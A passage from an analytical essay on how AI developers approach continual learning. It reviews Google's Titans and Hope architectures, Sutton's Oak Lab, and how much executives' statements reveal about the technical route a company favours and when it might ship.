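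The test models had between 170 million and 760 million weights. They outperformed the other designs of their size on most language tests and could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the model, reports that the results were hard to reproduce because the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

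Titans also retains less than its changing weights suggest. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up, prefers the phrase "test time memorization" to "test time training" because what the memory has learned typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared. Used this way, Titans is a form of long context that uses less compute. A developer could save the memory's weights for each user's next session, which would make it a weight update, but errors and outdated rules could then accumulate across sessions.

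### Nested Learning and its limits

Almost a year later, the same line of research produced a more ambitious design. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary transformer as updating at only two speeds. The part that compares tokens adapts to every new one, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The paper likens this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

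Their model, Hope, fills the gap with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Fast blocks pick up new information but soon lose it, while slow blocks change little and retain information longer. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it and can partly restore it. The chain follows a version of the Titans memory that also learns how to adjust its own updates.

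Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. For most of their continual learning tests, they instead converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights so that different blocks updated at different speeds. Hope is commonly criticised for being small. The roboticist Chris Paxton, quoted in Transformer, compared its 1.3 billion weights with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro and thought it "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". The converted models narrow that gap, but the largest still has less than a hundredth of his figure for Gemini.

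The experiment most relevant to forgetting had models study two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context and then translate phrases into English. When an ordinary model studied one language after the other, its scores fell nearly to what it could manage from its original training alone. Hope with three extra levels of memory forgot much less, and almost matched the scores the ordinary model had achieved when it studied each language separately. However, the sequence had only two tasks, and as Transformer notes, Google's tests didn't check whether Hope could acquire new skills in real-world settings.

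Hope is also worse than an ordinary transformer at recalling details from short texts, which would matter in office work such as bookkeeping, where invoice numbers must be exact. The transformer scored higher on all six tests of this kind, in one case by 67.3 per cent to 41.9. A variant of Hope that keeps full attention finds facts in long texts about as well as a transformer does, but it loses the saving in computation.

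Behrouz and colleagues are cautious about their results. They write that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general" and see it as a natural result of squeezing information into a network of limited size. Transformer reports that when an investor asked Behrouz how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

The paper also leaves out much of what Hassabis asked for. Brains consolidate memories in two stages. The first happens during or soon after learning. In the second, which happens largely during sleep, the brain replays recent experience and moves it into long-term storage. Nested Learning deals only with the first stage, though Behrouz and colleagues say the second is at least as important.

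### Does a paper show what a company will ship?

A published paper shows that a company pays some of its researchers to explore a route, but so far there is little evidence that Titans or Nested Learning will reach customers. In a footnote to Titans, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni promised results from larger models. The largest version of Titans in the main comparison in Nested Learning has 1.3 billion weights. Outsiders can't tell whether Google never ran bigger trials, ran them and was disappointed, or kept good results to itself.

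Publication is ambiguous in the same way. A company has good reason to keep quiet about a method that its next product depends on, so a detailed paper may mean the company has no such plans for it. But Google published the transformer in 2017, and the whole industry later built on it.

Developers also have practical reasons to wait. Bing Liu told Transformer that systems with several parts learning in parallel can get "really hard to control", because when something goes wrong the developer doesn't know which part caused it. A company with millions of customers would have to solve that problem before releasing such a system, and no benchmark score shows that it has.

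Google's products use other routes. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older flagship, could take in about two million tokens. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building commercial applications, lets customers train small add-on weights for Gemini, but the customer chooses the examples and starts the training, so the model isn't learning by itself. Google has also published new architectures, but its best-known scientist has asked for something that none of these approaches fully provides.

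### Sutton and learning in the weights

Sutton's position is much clearer. He regards all learning as continual, so he sees no need for a separate training phase before release.

In the design that Oak Lab is named after, every part learns all the time. Each weight has its own step size, a number that sets how far the weight moves in response to an error, and the system adjusts these numbers from experience. A weight that stores settled knowledge can have a tiny step size and barely move, while other weights can still learn new material. The agent also sets itself small tasks, learns how to do them and uses the results to plan.

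Sutton's published research goes in the same direction. In 2024 he, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in *Nature* that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on a long series of tasks. The networks kept that ability if the algorithm continually reset a small share of their least-used units. These networks were far smaller than a commercial language model, so the result doesn't show that the method works at the scale Oak Lab is aiming for.

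Sutton's words, papers and company therefore all agree on the route. His confidence that it will succeed deserves the same discount as before.

| Developer | What its people say | What it publishes or sells | Likely main route until the end of 2027 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Longer context is one of several ideas | Million-token windows, saved notes | Longer context with written memory | Moderate |
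| OpenAI | Continual learning grows out of in-context learning; ChatGPT needs better memory | Automatic summaries and notes | Longer context with written memory | Moderate to high |
| Google | Models should consolidate experience as brains do | Long windows, add-on weights, papers on new architectures | Unclear | Low |
| Oak Lab | Agents should learn all the time | Algorithms for networks that keep learning | Weight updates | Very high |

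DeepSeek isn't in the table because Liang admitted to investors that his team doesn't yet know which route will work, according to ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes of their meeting.

### Are statements better evidence of route than of timing?

There are good reasons to think so. A chief executive can say "soon" without knowing anything about the research, but it is harder to talk for several minutes about training lengths and the key-value cache unless somebody in the company works on them. Leaders also have less to gain by shading the answer. Investors care a great deal about when a product will arrive, and most of them care much less about whether it keeps its knowledge in notes or in weights. (Start-ups that sell a method are an exception.)

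Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that OpenAI's main route until the end of 2027 will leave the weights unchanged rather than update them. The forecaster also assumes that Pachocki has an 80 per cent chance of explaining continual learning in terms of in-context learning if the weights stay unchanged, and a 30 per cent chance if OpenAI plans to update them. If he does explain it that way, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, and the probability that OpenAI will leave the weights unchanged rises from 50 to 73 per cent. These inputs are assumptions, like those behind the ratio of 1.6 for an optimistic statement about timing, but they illustrate how much a statement about the route could change a forecast.

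The 30 per cent is the most questionable input. Every large developer already has models that learn in context, so a speaker who describes continual learning that way can claim years of progress, whatever the company is planning. If there was a 60 per cent chance that Pachocki would talk like this even with weight updates as the main plan, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the forecast rises only to 57 per cent. The statement would then be weaker evidence about the route than the optimistic remark was about timing.

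Secrecy has a similar effect. Amodei said he had a bunch of ideas and named the one his rivals were certain to be pursuing already. He would probably have named the same one even if Anthropic's best idea had been different. His remark is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic is working on longer context, but very weak evidence that it isn't working on weight updates. Large companies can fund several routes at once, as Google does, and their leaders tend to talk about the least sensitive one.

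Readers can't tell which route a developer favours from general vocabulary. Amodei told Patel that his view of scaling was basically the same as Sutton's "bitter lesson", and Pachocki apparently invoked it too. Yet Sutton has founded a company on the belief that today's language models are the wrong thing to scale. Even the term "continual learning" covers different projects. Dohare told Transformer that many people who post about AI use it to refer only to language models, while many academics use it for every kind of AI system, including robots.

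So a statement reveals the route a developer favours when it describes a specific technique and comes from someone who directs the work. Pachocki meets that standard better than Amodei, who no longer follows the engineering, or Hassabis, who was handing over Gemini. Slogans don't reveal the route, and neither do descriptions that also fit the company's existing products.

Evidence about route can also reverse what a statement seems to imply about timing. Suppose that OpenAI has a 30 per cent chance of releasing a general model that learns in its weights by the end of 2027 if weight updates are its main route, and a 5 per cent chance if they aren't. At even odds between the routes, the forecast is about 18 per cent. After the shift to a 73 per cent probability that weight updates aren't the main route, it falls to about 12 per cent. On these figures, a forecaster who hears OpenAI's chief scientist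 say that continual learning is what his company is building should become more doubtful that it will release such a model by then.

### Signs of a change of route

Speakers can stretch "continual learning" to cover what they already have, so remarks about what a model retains after its context is cleared are better evidence of the route a developer favours. If Pachocki began to distinguish learning within a session from retaining what was learned, or described how OpenAI protects a model's old abilities during an update, he would be talking about a different problem from the one he described in March. If Amodei began calling the obstacle a research problem instead of an engineering one, that would suggest longer context had disappointed Anthropic.

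Contracts and test reports would be harder to explain away. A developer that planned to update a model's weights using business customers' work would need their permission, and would have to promise that one firm's corrections won't reach a competitor. It would need a way to restore an earlier version when an update goes wrong. It would also have to repeat its safety tests as the model changed, for the reason Choi gave, and a published schedule for doing so would be hard to fake. The single knowledge cutoff date that developers now publish for each release would no longer make sense.

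Job advertisements can show which route a developer favours if they describe the work. An advert for engineers to compress the key-value cache suggests longer context, and one for staff to test and withdraw add-on weights for thousands of customers suggests weight updates. An advert for a "continual learning researcher" fits any route. Departures are informative too. The people who left OpenAI to work on continual learning may have concluded that the company wouldn't give their methods priority, though they may instead have left for the money on offer to new laboratories.

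At Google, the sign to look for is either a version of Hope or Titans with tens of billions of weights, or its inventors moving to Kavukcuoglu's Gemini team and then no longer publishing papers. Oak Lab would be changing route if it started from an existing language model instead of an agent that learns from its own experience.
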